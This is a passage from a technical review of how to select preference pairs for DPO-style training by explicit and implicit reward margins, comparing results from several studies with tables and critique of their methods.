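| Random | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| Similar IFD scores | 13.93% | 28.19% | 11.12% | 34.95% |
| Widest explicit margin | 16.61% | 26.28% | 21.11% | 35.10% |
| Widest implicit margin | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
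| BeeS | 19.53% | 30.03% | 21.67% | 36.36% |
| Full dataset | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

Selecting the pairs with the widest explicit margins beat random selection in all four comparisons. On the original UltraFeedback, it scored lower than training on the full dataset for both models (16.61% against 17.32%, and 26.28% against 28.64%), but on the on-policy variant it scored higher. With the instruct models, selecting pairs whose two responses had similar IFD scores did about as well as selecting by explicit margin, or better.

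BeeS beat the full dataset in every column, with length-controlled gains of 1.4 to 4.1 points. The abstract's claim of a 3 to 8 point gain does not match these results. Raw win rates rose by 3.6 to 4.0 points, and adjusting for length shrinks the gain in three of the four columns.

BeeS also beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The implicit margin was better on UltraFeedback, and the explicit margin was better on the on-policy variant. Combining them still helps a developer who doesn't know in advance which will work better, but these results give little evidence that it adds much beyond that.

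The success of wide implicit margins in BeeS does not conflict with the way DPO weights pairs, because the margins came from a separate small model. They provide a second check on each label, not a measure of how much the 8B model being trained still has to learn.

Deng and colleagues then compared BeeS with full-dataset training on three other instruction-tuned models. BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% for Qwen-2.5-14B. These comparisons include no random subset of the same size, so they show that the method transfers to other models but not why it works. Deng and colleagues did not repeat their training runs or report error bars. The larger gains are unlikely to be noise, but differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

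BeeS also filtered pairs during iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses in each round. A reward model selected the pair of responses with the largest margin for each of 20,000 prompts, and BeeS kept a quarter of those pairs. After the first round, the base model's length-controlled win rate was about a point lower with the filter than without it, but after three rounds it was higher, at 32.3% against 29.0%. Further filtering can therefore help even after one reward model has selected the widest-margin pair for each prompt.

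Selecting the pairs with the widest margins can also make training less stable. When Deng and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 and trained on the 6,000 pairs with the widest explicit or implicit margins, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text. Win rates dropped by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600. A lower learning rate or a single epoch prevented the problem.

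### Removing wrong labels without requiring wide margins

A filter that keeps every pair with a positive margin, however narrow, would show how much of any improvement comes from removing suspect labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this filter on five public datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They scored all the responses with one reward model, FsfairX, which agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen-2.5-7B model with DPO on each dataset, with and without the pairs FsfairX disagreed with.

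The average score over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Scores on IFEval, the only one of the 14 that tests instruction following directly, rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Each gain is small, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance. The filter raises the average margin by removing pairs with negative margins, but it keeps pairs with narrow positive margins. *RLTHF* similarly found that reversing suspect labels helped, without removing any pairs.

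Djuhera and colleagues also compared this filter with one that requires a wide margin. They filtered HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, to keep either the pairs in which the chosen response outscored the rejected one or the pairs with a reward gap above the 60th percentile. The table shows average scores on two public collections of six benchmarks each, mostly about knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The second collection includes IFEval.

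| Pairs kept from HelpSteer3 | Llama, first collection | Llama, second collection | Qwen, first collection | Qwen, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.46 | 39.21 | 65.74 | 47.44 |
| Chosen response scores higher | 63.98 | 39.61 | 66.02 | 47.73 |
| Gap above the 60th percentile | 63.22 | 37.70 | 65.42 | 46.59 |

Removing the pairs with negative margins improved all four scores, while keeping only the pairs with the widest margins lowered all four. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to separating the effect of a margin's sign from the effect of its width. If the margin is the chosen score minus the rejected one, and the reward model scores the chosen response higher in most pairs, both filters remove every pair with a negative margin. In that case, the model does worse when the filter also removes correctly ordered pairs with smaller margins.

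Keeping only the wide-margin pairs also leaves less data, perhaps about half as many pairs as keeping all the correctly ordered ones, so the lower scores could come from the smaller dataset. Training on a random sample of the correctly ordered pairs, the same size as the wide-margin set, would settle this. It is also unclear from the description of the experiment whether the margin is signed. If it is an absolute difference, the wide-margin set still contains pairs in which the rejected response scores much higher than the chosen one, and the comparison shows only that those pairs are harmful. The differences in the results are also small enough that repeated runs would help.

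Another comparison in the paper deserves little weight because its table probably contains errors. It compares the quarter of pairs with the widest margins, with and without a filter on prompt quality, to the paper's own data mixture, and the wide-margin pairs do worse. But with the filter, the scores for wide-margin pairs match those for an earlier version of the mixture, which had no margin requirement, to the second decimal on all 14 benchmarks for both models. Without the filter, Qwen's scores are within 0.03 points of its scores for an unfiltered dataset on every benchmark. Separate training runs on different data are unlikely to agree this closely.

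### When extra width could still help

Filtering by the sign of the margin relies on the reward model, which can be wrong too. Suppose that a dataset's labels are right 75% of the time, and that a calibrated reward model makes its errors independently of the annotators. A label then has a 13% chance of being right at a margin of −3, 83% at 0.5, and 98% at 3. Removing pairs with clearly negative margins therefore removes mostly wrong labels. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 3 removes more errors, but most of the pairs it discards have correct labels.

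How much it helps to keep only the widest-margin pairs depends on how reliable the narrow pairs are and how many pairs the developer can spare. The 2026 paper *ξ-DPO* gives some evidence from a method that reduces the weight, in the training loss, of pairs whose implicit gap exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is set so that about 95% or 99.9% of the pairs fall below it. On a Llama-3 dataset with small gaps and reliable rankings, the higher cut-off, which leaves nearly all the widest pairs at full weight, sharply reduced performance and made the model repeat itself. On a Mistral dataset with large gaps, the lower cut-off did worse. The paper's explanation is that wide pairs in the Mistral data compensate for others that are weak or wrongly ordered. That fits the label-noise account, although the experiment reweights pairs during training rather than removing them from the dataset.

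### What filters throw away

A margin filter can also discard useful prompts and good responses. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture called UltraMix from their five datasets. They kept clear prompts that were not very easy, required the chosen response to outscore the rejected one, and dropped pairs whose chosen response had a low reward compared with others in its dataset. The Llama model trained on the first version scored 79.4% on IFEval, compared with 80.4% when trained on TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. The filters had removed many information-seeking and reasoning prompts.

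Djuhera and colleagues then added back mathematics and coding pairs, followed by more information-seeking and reasoning pairs, some with prompts of only average quality. The final mixture reached 81.1% on IFEval and beat TuluDPO on average while being 30% smaller. They attribute the last step's improvement to 3,000 added pairs, but their composition figures imply that more than that changed. The average fell below TuluDPO's when they removed only the reward filter from the recipe, and also when they applied the reward filter alone to the pooled datasets.

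UltraMix sets a minimum reward for the chosen response but no minimum margin above zero. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to keep high-reward responses in the data. If the training pairs contain none, DPO has no direct signal to make such responses more likely. Filters should therefore preserve good responses as well as clear preferences.

The ice-rink prompt shows how a margin filter can fail to do this. Suppose one pair has the essay as the chosen response, with a reward of −1, and a response that only repeats "ice rink" as the rejected one, with a reward of −9. Another pair has the full keyed answer as the chosen response and the one with the vague location as the rejected one. The margins are 8 and 0.5, so a filter for wide margins would keep the first pair and drop the second. The model would then train on a chosen response that leaves out all three keys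 the user asked for.

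## Why do some studies find that narrow margins teach more?

A filter for wide explicit margins drops close comparisons, such as the two keyed answers that differ only in the location. Qi and colleagues tested whether close pairs, as measured by the implicit margin, are better training data, and their results favour low margins. Deng and colleagues, however, found that wide implicit margins worked well on most of their datasets. Much of this conflict comes from different ways of measuring the implicit margin, but some of it is real disagreement.

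### Training on the lowest margins

Qi and colleagues computed the margins with a Llama-3-8B model already trained with DPO, using its version before preference training as the reference model. They kept the 10% of pairs in each dataset with the lowest signed margins.

They applied this to SHP, which has 385,000 human preferences, and three datasets that they class as synthetic: Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model with DPO on each subset, and GPT-4o judged its answers on AlpacaEval 2. They also trained small reward models on the same subsets and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher.

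| Dataset | Win rate, lowest 10% | Win rate, random 10% | Win rate, all pairs | RewardBench, lowest 10% | RewardBench, random 10% | RewardBench, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

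The lowest-margin pairs beat random pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate. A gain that small on 805 prompts could easily be chance, although it appeared on all four datasets.

The reward models gained more, scoring 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than with random selection, but three of the four did better still with all the data. Most of the improvement was on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, where the lowest-margin pairs beat random ones by 2 to 14 points. On reasoning, the lowest-margin pairs did worse than random ones for three of the four datasets. So close comparisons may mainly teach a reward model to judge other close comparisons. That would fit the information argument for narrow margins, which is about estimating a reward, not training a chat model.

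Response length explains part of the gain. The implicit margin adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so long responses can produce larger gaps in either direction. The selected pairs were longer than average. When Qi and colleagues instead selected the longest 10% of Skywork, the reward model scored 73.0%, about a quarter of the way from its score with random selection to its score with their own method.

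A larger problem is that the pairs with the lowest margins may not be close. If the selecting model scores the rejected response higher in at least 10% of a dataset's pairs, every pair in the bottom 10% has a negative margin, and the method selects those instead of pairs the model scores almost equally. This is quite likely, since a reward model ranked 20–30% of pairs opposite to their labels in most of the public datasets that Djuhera and colleagues checked.

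Results on SHP suggest that the pairs with the very smallest margins are poor training data. A reward model trained on the bottom 5% of pairs scored 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the bottom 10% and 71.1% for the bottom 15%. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the bottom 5% contains about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that scored 73.3%.

Qi and colleagues did not train on the widest implicit margins for comparison. Their closest baseline is a method they call SDPO, which they describe as favouring wide policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty. It did no better than random selection on length-controlled win rate. However, the paper they cite for SDPO describes a different method, which doesn't use reward-model uncertainty and keeps about half of the data instead of a tenth.

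### Pairs that are too hard

That paper, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), argues that training on pairs too difficult for a model makes the model worse. Its measure of difficulty starts from how late in training the model learns a pair. For each held-out pair, Gao and colleagues recorded the step after which its implicit margin stayed above 0.4. Over 40 runs, with four models and ten samples of the training data, the models learned the pairs in much the same order.

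Tracking every pair at every step takes a lot of compute, so they use the validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half, train a model on one half with DPO, and compute the DPO loss of each pair in the other half. Then they swap the halves and do the same. They repeat this with three random splits and average the results. The average loss has a correlation of about 0.93 with the original measure.

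The DPO loss is 0.05 at an implicit margin of 3, 0.69 at 0 and 3.05 at −3. A pair counts as easy if its margin is wide and positive, and as hard if its margin is narrow or negative. Gao and colleagues write about difficulty rather than margins, but the easy pairs they keep are the ones with wide margins.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback:

| Test | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
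|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

These gains are large, but the paper's headline figure of 9–16 points uses the raw win rate, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. With length control, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. The DPO scores also come from the paper that introduced SimPO, so differences in training set-up may explain some of the improvement.

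In separate runs on four models and two datasets, training on easy pairs consistently gave better results than training on the full data in random order, as judged by a reward model. It made little difference whether the model saw the easy pairs in order of difficulty or shuffled, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

Wrong labels are an obvious possible explanation, because a mislabelled pair should have a negative margin. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a small, high-quality dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. But this result only rules out that most of those labels were wrong, because if 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. Their second test, on UltraFeedback, is more convincing. They corrected only the labels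 that disagreed with a reward model, ArmoRM, and the length-controlled win rate rose by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. That evidence depends on ArmoRM finding most of the errors.

Gao and colleagues instead think that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen models of different sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard. The 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, while the 14B model could use 81%. That supports their view, but label noise could produce the same pattern if each model sorted the pairs itself. A larger model is probably better at recognising wrong labels, so it would place more of them at the end of the order and could train on more pairs before they did harm.

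Their results don't support taking only the very widest margins either. When they kept too small a share of easy pairs, performance fell again.

### Deriving alignment potential

Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of margin into one score, *alignment potential*, which is higher for pairs with a wide explicit margin and a narrow implicit one. The score is based on the fact that the two margins are equal at the optimum, because the term β log Z(x) cancels within each pair. Before the model reaches the optimum, the gap between the margins measures how much it still has to change. For the ice-rink pair, the gap was 2.5 early in training and had closed by the late stage.

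The distance from the optimum is the absolute value of this gap. DPO only ever pushes the implicit margin up, though, so a model that has overshot has nothing to gain from more training on the pair. Huang and colleagues therefore drop the absolute value and get a first score:

M₊ = explicit margin − implicit margin

This score fails badly when the reward model is wrong, as in the pair with margins of 6.2 and −5.5. The prompt gives the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn* and asks what Zulu soldiers are called, with an instruction to reply "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The plot doesn't say. One response points this out and gives "No answer", while the other replies "Impis". The reward model preferred "Impis" by 6.2, so the response that followed the instruction became the rejected one. The language model preferred the correct response by 5.5. The score is

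M₊ = 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7

This is nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a developer who selected by M₊ would be almost certain to keep the pair. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of each margin separately:

M_AP = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin| = 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7

The average for this score is about 1.3, so the pair now ranks below average. GPT-4 also judged a sample of 1,000 from the top 10% of pairs by each score. Its judgments matched the labels more often for the pairs selected by M_AP.

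Because M_AP uses absolute values, it avoids pairs on which the two models strongly disagree, whichever model is mistaken. If the reward model had been right about the Zulu question and the language model wrong, by the same amounts, the pair would have been one of the most useful in the dataset, but its score would still have been 0.7.

In practice, the score also departs from the derivation. Every DPO implicit margin is zero before training, so M_AP would equal the explicit margin. Huang and colleagues therefore use SimPO's implicit reward, which is based on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). They divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit one by a weight, α, considering values between 0.25 and 5. It doesn't follow from the derivation that a per-token likelihood gap should equal the explicit margin at the optimum.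 The M_AP used in practice is better understood as a weighted combination of two criteria, a wide reward gap and responses that are about equally likely under the model.

### How well alignment potential selects pairs

Huang and colleagues tested the alignment potential score on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. Each model generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM labeled them. The researchers then used SimPO to train each model on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential, about 24,000 pairs. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points on one model and 6.2 on the other. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points.

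Selecting by the widest explicit margins or by the narrowest implicit margins also beat random selection, but by less than alignment potential did. Alignment potential remained the best rule with labels from PairRM, and also when Gemma was trained with DPO. However, it has an advantage over the other two rules because its weight α can be adjusted to the dataset. A very small α gives almost the same ranking as the explicit margin alone, and a very large one almost the same as the implicit margin alone, so the best of several values will tend to match or beat either rule.

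A second experiment roughly shows how much the implicit margin adds. Huang and colleagues started every run with pairs for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then added 10,000 pairs, either for more UltraFeedback prompts or for new prompts the model wrote by modifying old ones. They selected the pairs for the new prompts by explicit margin or by alignment potential. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

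| Pairs added | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More UltraFeedback prompts | 42.67% | 35.75% | 62.56% | 66.43% |
| New prompts, widest explicit margin | 39.97% | 41.12% | 63.32% | 66.78% |
| New prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.82% | 43.76% | 63.88% | 66.85% |

Accounting for the implicit margin added nearly 3 points for Llama but only 0.6 and 0.1 for Gemma. For Llama with DPO, the new prompts with the highest alignment potential did no better than ordinary UltraFeedback prompts.

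### What the convergence theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO needs less than half as many steps to reach a given error if it always trains on the pair with the largest gap between its two margins, rather than on random pairs. In their model, one step on a pair reduces error in proportion to the square of its gap. The squared gap averages 2V for a random pair and is at least 4V for the largest-gap pair, where V is the variance of the policy's errors across responses. In a simulation with ten possible responses, random sampling took about six times as many steps.

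The proof assumes the policy has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, so training on one pair has no effect on other responses. Real language models use shared parameters for all responses. The proof also assumes the best possible learning rate at each step and labels that give the exact Bradley–Terry probability under the true reward. A dataset that only marks one response as chosen doesn't contain that probability.

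The theorem also selects pairs differently from the experiments. It uses the plain distance between the margins, without the correction that lowered the Zulu pair's score, and finds the largest gap again after every step, while Huang and colleagues score the pairs once before each round of training. Random sampling reaches the same optimum in the theorem, only more slowly. So the theorem gives a reason to expect faster learning from large gaps when the rewards are correct, but it can't explain why a model trained on 40% of the data would end up better than one trained on all of it.

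### Four versions of the implicit margin

The four studies measure the implicit margin in different ways:

| Study | Model that supplies the probabilities | How the margin is calculated | Implicit margins favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | A 3B model, after DPO on 2,000 pairs from the dataset | Signed, relative to a reference model | Widest |
| Gao and colleagues | The model to be trained, after DPO on half the dataset | Signed, relative to a reference model | Widest |
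| Qi and colleagues | A separate 8B model that has already gone through DPO | Signed, relative to a reference model | Lowest |
| Huang and colleagues | The model to be trained, before DPO | Absolute, per token, no reference model | Narrowest |

The same pair can have a wide margin by Deng and colleagues' measure and a narrow one by Huang and colleagues' measure, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Before training, the keyed answer to the ice-rink question had a log-probability of −20 and the essay −300. If the keyed answer has 20 tokens and the essay 270, the averages are −1.0 and −1.1 per token. The gap is only 0.1, which is probably narrow by Huang and colleagues' measure. A small model that has had some DPO training on similar pairs might give the same pair an implicit margin of 3, which is wide by Deng and colleagues' measure, so both rules would favour the pair.

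The two measures also capture different things. A wide margin from a model that has seen some of the dataset's preferences is a sign that the label is right, while a narrow likelihood gap in the untrained model suggests that it doesn't yet separate the two responses. A good training pair can have both, so the two findings are compatible. A developer could use the first measure to check the label and the second to see whether the model has something left to learn.

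### The disagreement that remains

The different definitions don't explain why Qi and colleagues disagree with Deng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. All three groups use a signed margin from a model tuned with DPO and tested it on UltraFeedback. A pair with a strongly negative margin would be among the first that Qi and colleagues select, while the other two groups would discard it. Huang and colleagues would usually discard it too, because its absolute margin is wide.

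The models that supplied the margins may explain some of this. Deng et al. and Gao et al. tuned theirs on pairs from the dataset they were filtering, so a strongly negative margin means that a label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data. Qi et al. used a ready-made model, which might give a pair a low margin only because its preferences differ from the dataset's, in which case the label could well be correct. They got similar results with two other ready-made models but did not try one tuned on the dataset.

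The evidence against strongly negative margins is stronger than the evidence for narrow ones. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, pairs with strongly negative margins lowered win rates by tens of points compared with random selection, while Qi and colleagues report a gain of about one point for chat models. However, wide implicit margins are not reliable everywhere. On the TL;DR summaries, pairs with wide implicit margins also did worse than random pairs.

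It is less clear whether pairs with small positive margins teach more than pairs with wide positive ones, because none of the four studies compared training on equal numbers of each. Deng and colleagues' near-zero group did worse than random selection, but it included pairs with negative margins. Gao and colleagues found that a model can have too many easy pairs as well as too many hard ones, which suggests that intermediate margins work best.

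## How far apart should the two responses be when pairs are built by sampling?

A model that answers the same prompt many times will write both good and bad answers, so a developer can choose how large the reward gap in each pair is. The most common method is to pair the best answer with the worst. In experiments, a moderate gap consistently works better than a narrow one, but results differ on whether the widest gap is better still, worse or about the same.

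### Why more samples widen the margin

Developers who use this rule often draw five samples per prompt and score them with a reward model. An extra sample can't lower the highest score or raise the lowest, so the explicit margin can widen but never shrink as the number of samples, n, increases.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected margin is 1.1σ for two samples, 2.3σ for five, 3.7σ for 20 and 5.5σ for 200. Xiao, Ye and colleagues, in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, give an approximation for large n:

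expected margin ≈ 2σ√(2 log n)

The formula overestimates the margin at these sample sizes, giving 3.6σ for five samples and 6.5σ for 200, but it correctly shows that the margin keeps growing at a slowing rate as the number of samples increases.

Suppose the model's answers to the ice-rink question have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The keyed answer (2.0) is then two standard deviations above the mean, and the essay (−1.0) is one below. The essay could easily be the worst of five samples, but the worst of 200 would score about −2.7 if the rewards were normally distributed. In practice, the worst of 200 might be an answer that only repeats "ice rink".

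### Best against worst with up to 400 samples

Xiao and colleagues tested the rule on four models: their own fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the official instruction-tuned versions of both. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM scored the answers, and the model was then trained with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, next to the margins a normal distribution would give.

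| Samples per prompt | Expected margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | | 23.75% |
| 2 | 1.1σ | 31.86% |
| 5 | 2.3σ | 45.23% |
| 20 | 3.7σ | 46.88% |
| 60 | 4.6σ | 42.98% |
| 200 | 5.5σ | 43.11% |
| 400 | 5.9σ | 42.01% |

Going from two samples to five also helped the other three models, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. Beyond five samples, the rule stopped working reliably. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the fine-tuned Mistral model got worse. The official Mistral model improved slightly before it declined, and the fine-tuned Llama model's scores went up and down without a trend. The 1.7-point rise between 5 and 20 samples in the table could be noise, but all three results beyond 20 samples are lower by about four points or more.

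These runs can't show which half of the pair causes the trouble, because a larger n changes both the chosen and the rejected response.

### Twenty-one pairings

To vary the chosen and rejected responses separately, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's rewards. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring one, the highest-scoring one, and those closest to μ−2σ, μ−σ, μ, μ+σ and μ+2σ. They paired each of these with every lower one to make 21 datasets, then trained four models on each dataset, for a total of 84 models.

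In most cases the best pairing was a chosen response at μ+2σ with a rejected response at μ−2σ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% with it, about three points higher than when pairing the best and worst of five samples. Moving the rejected response to μ+σ, only one standard deviation below the chosen one, gave 34.63%. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairings for this model with 400 samples per prompt. In the table below, the margins for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses are again calculated assuming a normal distribution.

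| Rejected response | Chosen: highest reward | | Chosen: μ+2σ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Margin | Win rate | Margin | Win rate |
| μ+2σ | 1.0σ | 28.42% | | |
| μ+σ | 2.0σ | 42.32% | 1σ | 35.15% |
| μ | 3.0σ | 48.21% | 2σ | 46.79% |
| μ−σ | 4.0σ | 48.27% | 3σ | 48.41% |
| μ−2σ | 5.0σ | 49.09% | 4σ | 50.71% |
| Lowest reward | 5.9σ | 42.01% | 5.0σ | 39.35% |

The chosen response stays the same down each column, so the changes in win rate come from the rejected one. The win rate climbs steeply until the rejected response is about average for the model. It then rises only slightly until μ−2σ, and drops by 7 and 11 points at the lowest-scoring response. These drops are too large to be explained by the choice of 805 test prompts, and the 200-sample runs show a similar drop, from 48.12% to 43.11%.

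The width of the margin does not seem to cause the drop. Two pairings have a margin of about 5σ, but one scores 49.09% and the other, which uses the lowest-scoring response, scores 39.35%. Their chosen responses also differ, but swapping them changes the score by less than two points when the rejected response is at μ−2σ.

Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses at μ−3σ and μ−4σ, with the highest-scoring response as chosen. The win rates were 44.10% and 43.61%, close to the result for the lowest-scoring response. The three datasets probably contain many of the same responses, so these results are only weak further evidence that very wide margins hurt. With 200 samples from a normal distribution, only about a quarter of prompts would have any response below μ−3σ. For the rest, the response closest to μ−4σ is the lowest-scoring one.

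If rewards were normally distributed, the lowest of 200 would also be only about 0.7σ below the response at μ−2σ, which seems too small a gap to explain a five-point drop. The real distribution may have a long lower tail of broken answers, such as ones that repeat themselves or switch language. A model can learn to avoid those without learning much about what makes an ordinary answer better. Reading a sample of the lowest-scoring responses would be an easy way to check this.

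### Low training loss without a better model

Xiao and colleagues tracked the training loss for six pairings, and best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest. The loss also fell as n rose from 5 to 400, although the win rate did not improve. The loss hardly fell when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one and the rejected response was at μ+2σ. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model could not distinguish the two.

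*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* predicts that DPO converges faster on wide-margin pairs, and the loss curves fit that prediction. But the fastest convergence did not produce the best model, so theories of training speed are of limited use to a developer.

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. They substitute the expected margin into the term log σ(reward margin), where σ is the logistic function, not the standard deviation. As n grows, the margin widens and the term flattens out near zero. They argue that the model then learns little from the pairs and instead fits the peculiarities of extreme responses.

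The argument has a gap, because the DPO loss contains the implicit margin, not the reward model's scores. The flattening also depends on the reward model's units. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 5.9 standard deviations puts the term at −0.003, where the curve is almost flat, but if the standard deviation is 0.1, the same margin puts the term at −0.44.

A modified version of the argument is more plausible. If the model quickly learns to make terrible responses unlikely, the implicit margins of pairs containing them will widen early and the pairs' weights will shrink. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a rule that accounts for this. From each prompt's samples, it picks the pair with the largest product of score gap and estimated DPO weight. A pair with a gap of 3 and an implicit margin of 3 would score 3 × 0.05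 = 0.15. A pair with a gap of 1 and an implicit margin of 0 would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the rule would prefer the pair with the smaller gap.

Shrinking weights would explain a plateau better than a fall, since a pair with almost no weight should do little harm. For win rates to drop, the extreme pairs must either make the model worse or replace more useful pairs. A low β may cause some of this harm. Deng and colleagues found that models trained on wide-margin pairs sometimes produced chaotic text when β was 0.01, the value Xiao and colleagues used for three of their four models. The official Mistral model had a β of 0.1 and improved for longer but eventually declined too, so a low β is unlikely to be the full explanation.

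### Best of n against worst of five

Based on their findings, Xiao and colleagues propose using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all n samples as the chosen one. Drawing more samples then improves the chosen response without making the rejected one worse.

The paper describes the worst of five responses as a stand-in for the response at μ−2σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of the worst of five is closer to μ−1.2σ, though the table above suggests this makes little difference. With 200 samples, the recipe gives an expected margin of about 3.9σ, compared with 5.5σ for pairing the best response with the worst.

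Win rates rose steadily for all four models as n went from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell slightly after n = 100. When Xiao and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model, the win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose and then levelled off.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method with 400 samples, seven points above their own best-against-worst run with 400. But the SimPO paper reports 48.2% for DPO on the same starting model, using best-against-worst with only five samples. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% from that rule, so differences in set-up account for about three points, as much as the gain from their best pairing. The figures for their method also match those from the run that rejects the response at μ−2σ, on both the length-controlled and the raw win rate, so they may not come from the worst-of-five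 recipe.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one even worse brings limited returns. If so, extra samples help mainly by improving the chosen response. This argument fits the flat results between μ and μ−2σ, but not the drop when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one.

### Minimum margins in Direct Nash Optimization

Another way to control the gap is to set a minimum and keep every pair that meets it. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in a method that repeats sampling and DPO-style training over several rounds. In each round, the model writes five responses to a prompt and GPT-4 Turbo adds a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scores all six out of 6. A chosen response must score at least 5, and the rejected one must usually score at least two points lower.

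The filter helps justify treating each preference as certain. Scaling up the theoretical rewards also helps, but too much scaling makes the method need more data, so Rosset and colleagues use both.

They tested a margin filter only once, training one model on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least 1 point out of 10. The filtered data gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.60%, compared with 9.60% for the full set. This gain suggests that filtering by margin helps, but they trained each model only once, and they were selecting from existing pairs rather than building new ones.

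Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the method and varied the minimum margin from 1 to 5. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds, with GPT-4o supplying the sixth response and the ratings. GPT-4o was also both the opponent and the judge in the evaluation, so the win rates below are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues. Before this training, the model's win rate was 31.71%.

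| Minimum margin | Length-controlled win rate | Pairs selected | Average chosen rating | Average rejected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.60% | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 37.72% | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 38.99% | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 37.38% | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 38.13% | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 |

The highest win rate is at a margin of 3, but that could easily be due to chance, since the five results span only 2.4 points. Tsai and colleagues trained each model once, and the standard error of a single raw win rate in their tests is up to 1.9 points. Switching between two learning rates changed their win rates by 5 to 10 points. Another run with a minimum margin of 2, using a different version of their code, scored 43.90%, six points above the run in the table.

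The flat results don't show that the margin is unimportant either, because the number of pairs changes along with it. At a batch size of 32, the 148,764 pairs at a margin of 1 would fill about 4,650 training steps and the 1,815 pairs at a margin of 5 fewer than 60, not counting pairs replayed from earlier rounds. Yet the smaller set did about as well. If the model learns more from each wide-margin pair but has too few of them, the two effects could cancel. A comparison with equal numbers of pairs might favour the wide margin, or it might show that further training adds little after a few dozen steps.

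The sources of the responses change too. Pairs in which the model wrote both responses make up 53% of the data at a margin of 1 but only 14% at a margin of 5. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response in about 30% of pairs at the two lowest margins and 35–38% at the others. This could matter a good deal, since removing GPT-4o's responses from the main procedure cost about seven points in a separate test. (Response length also varied between the runs.)

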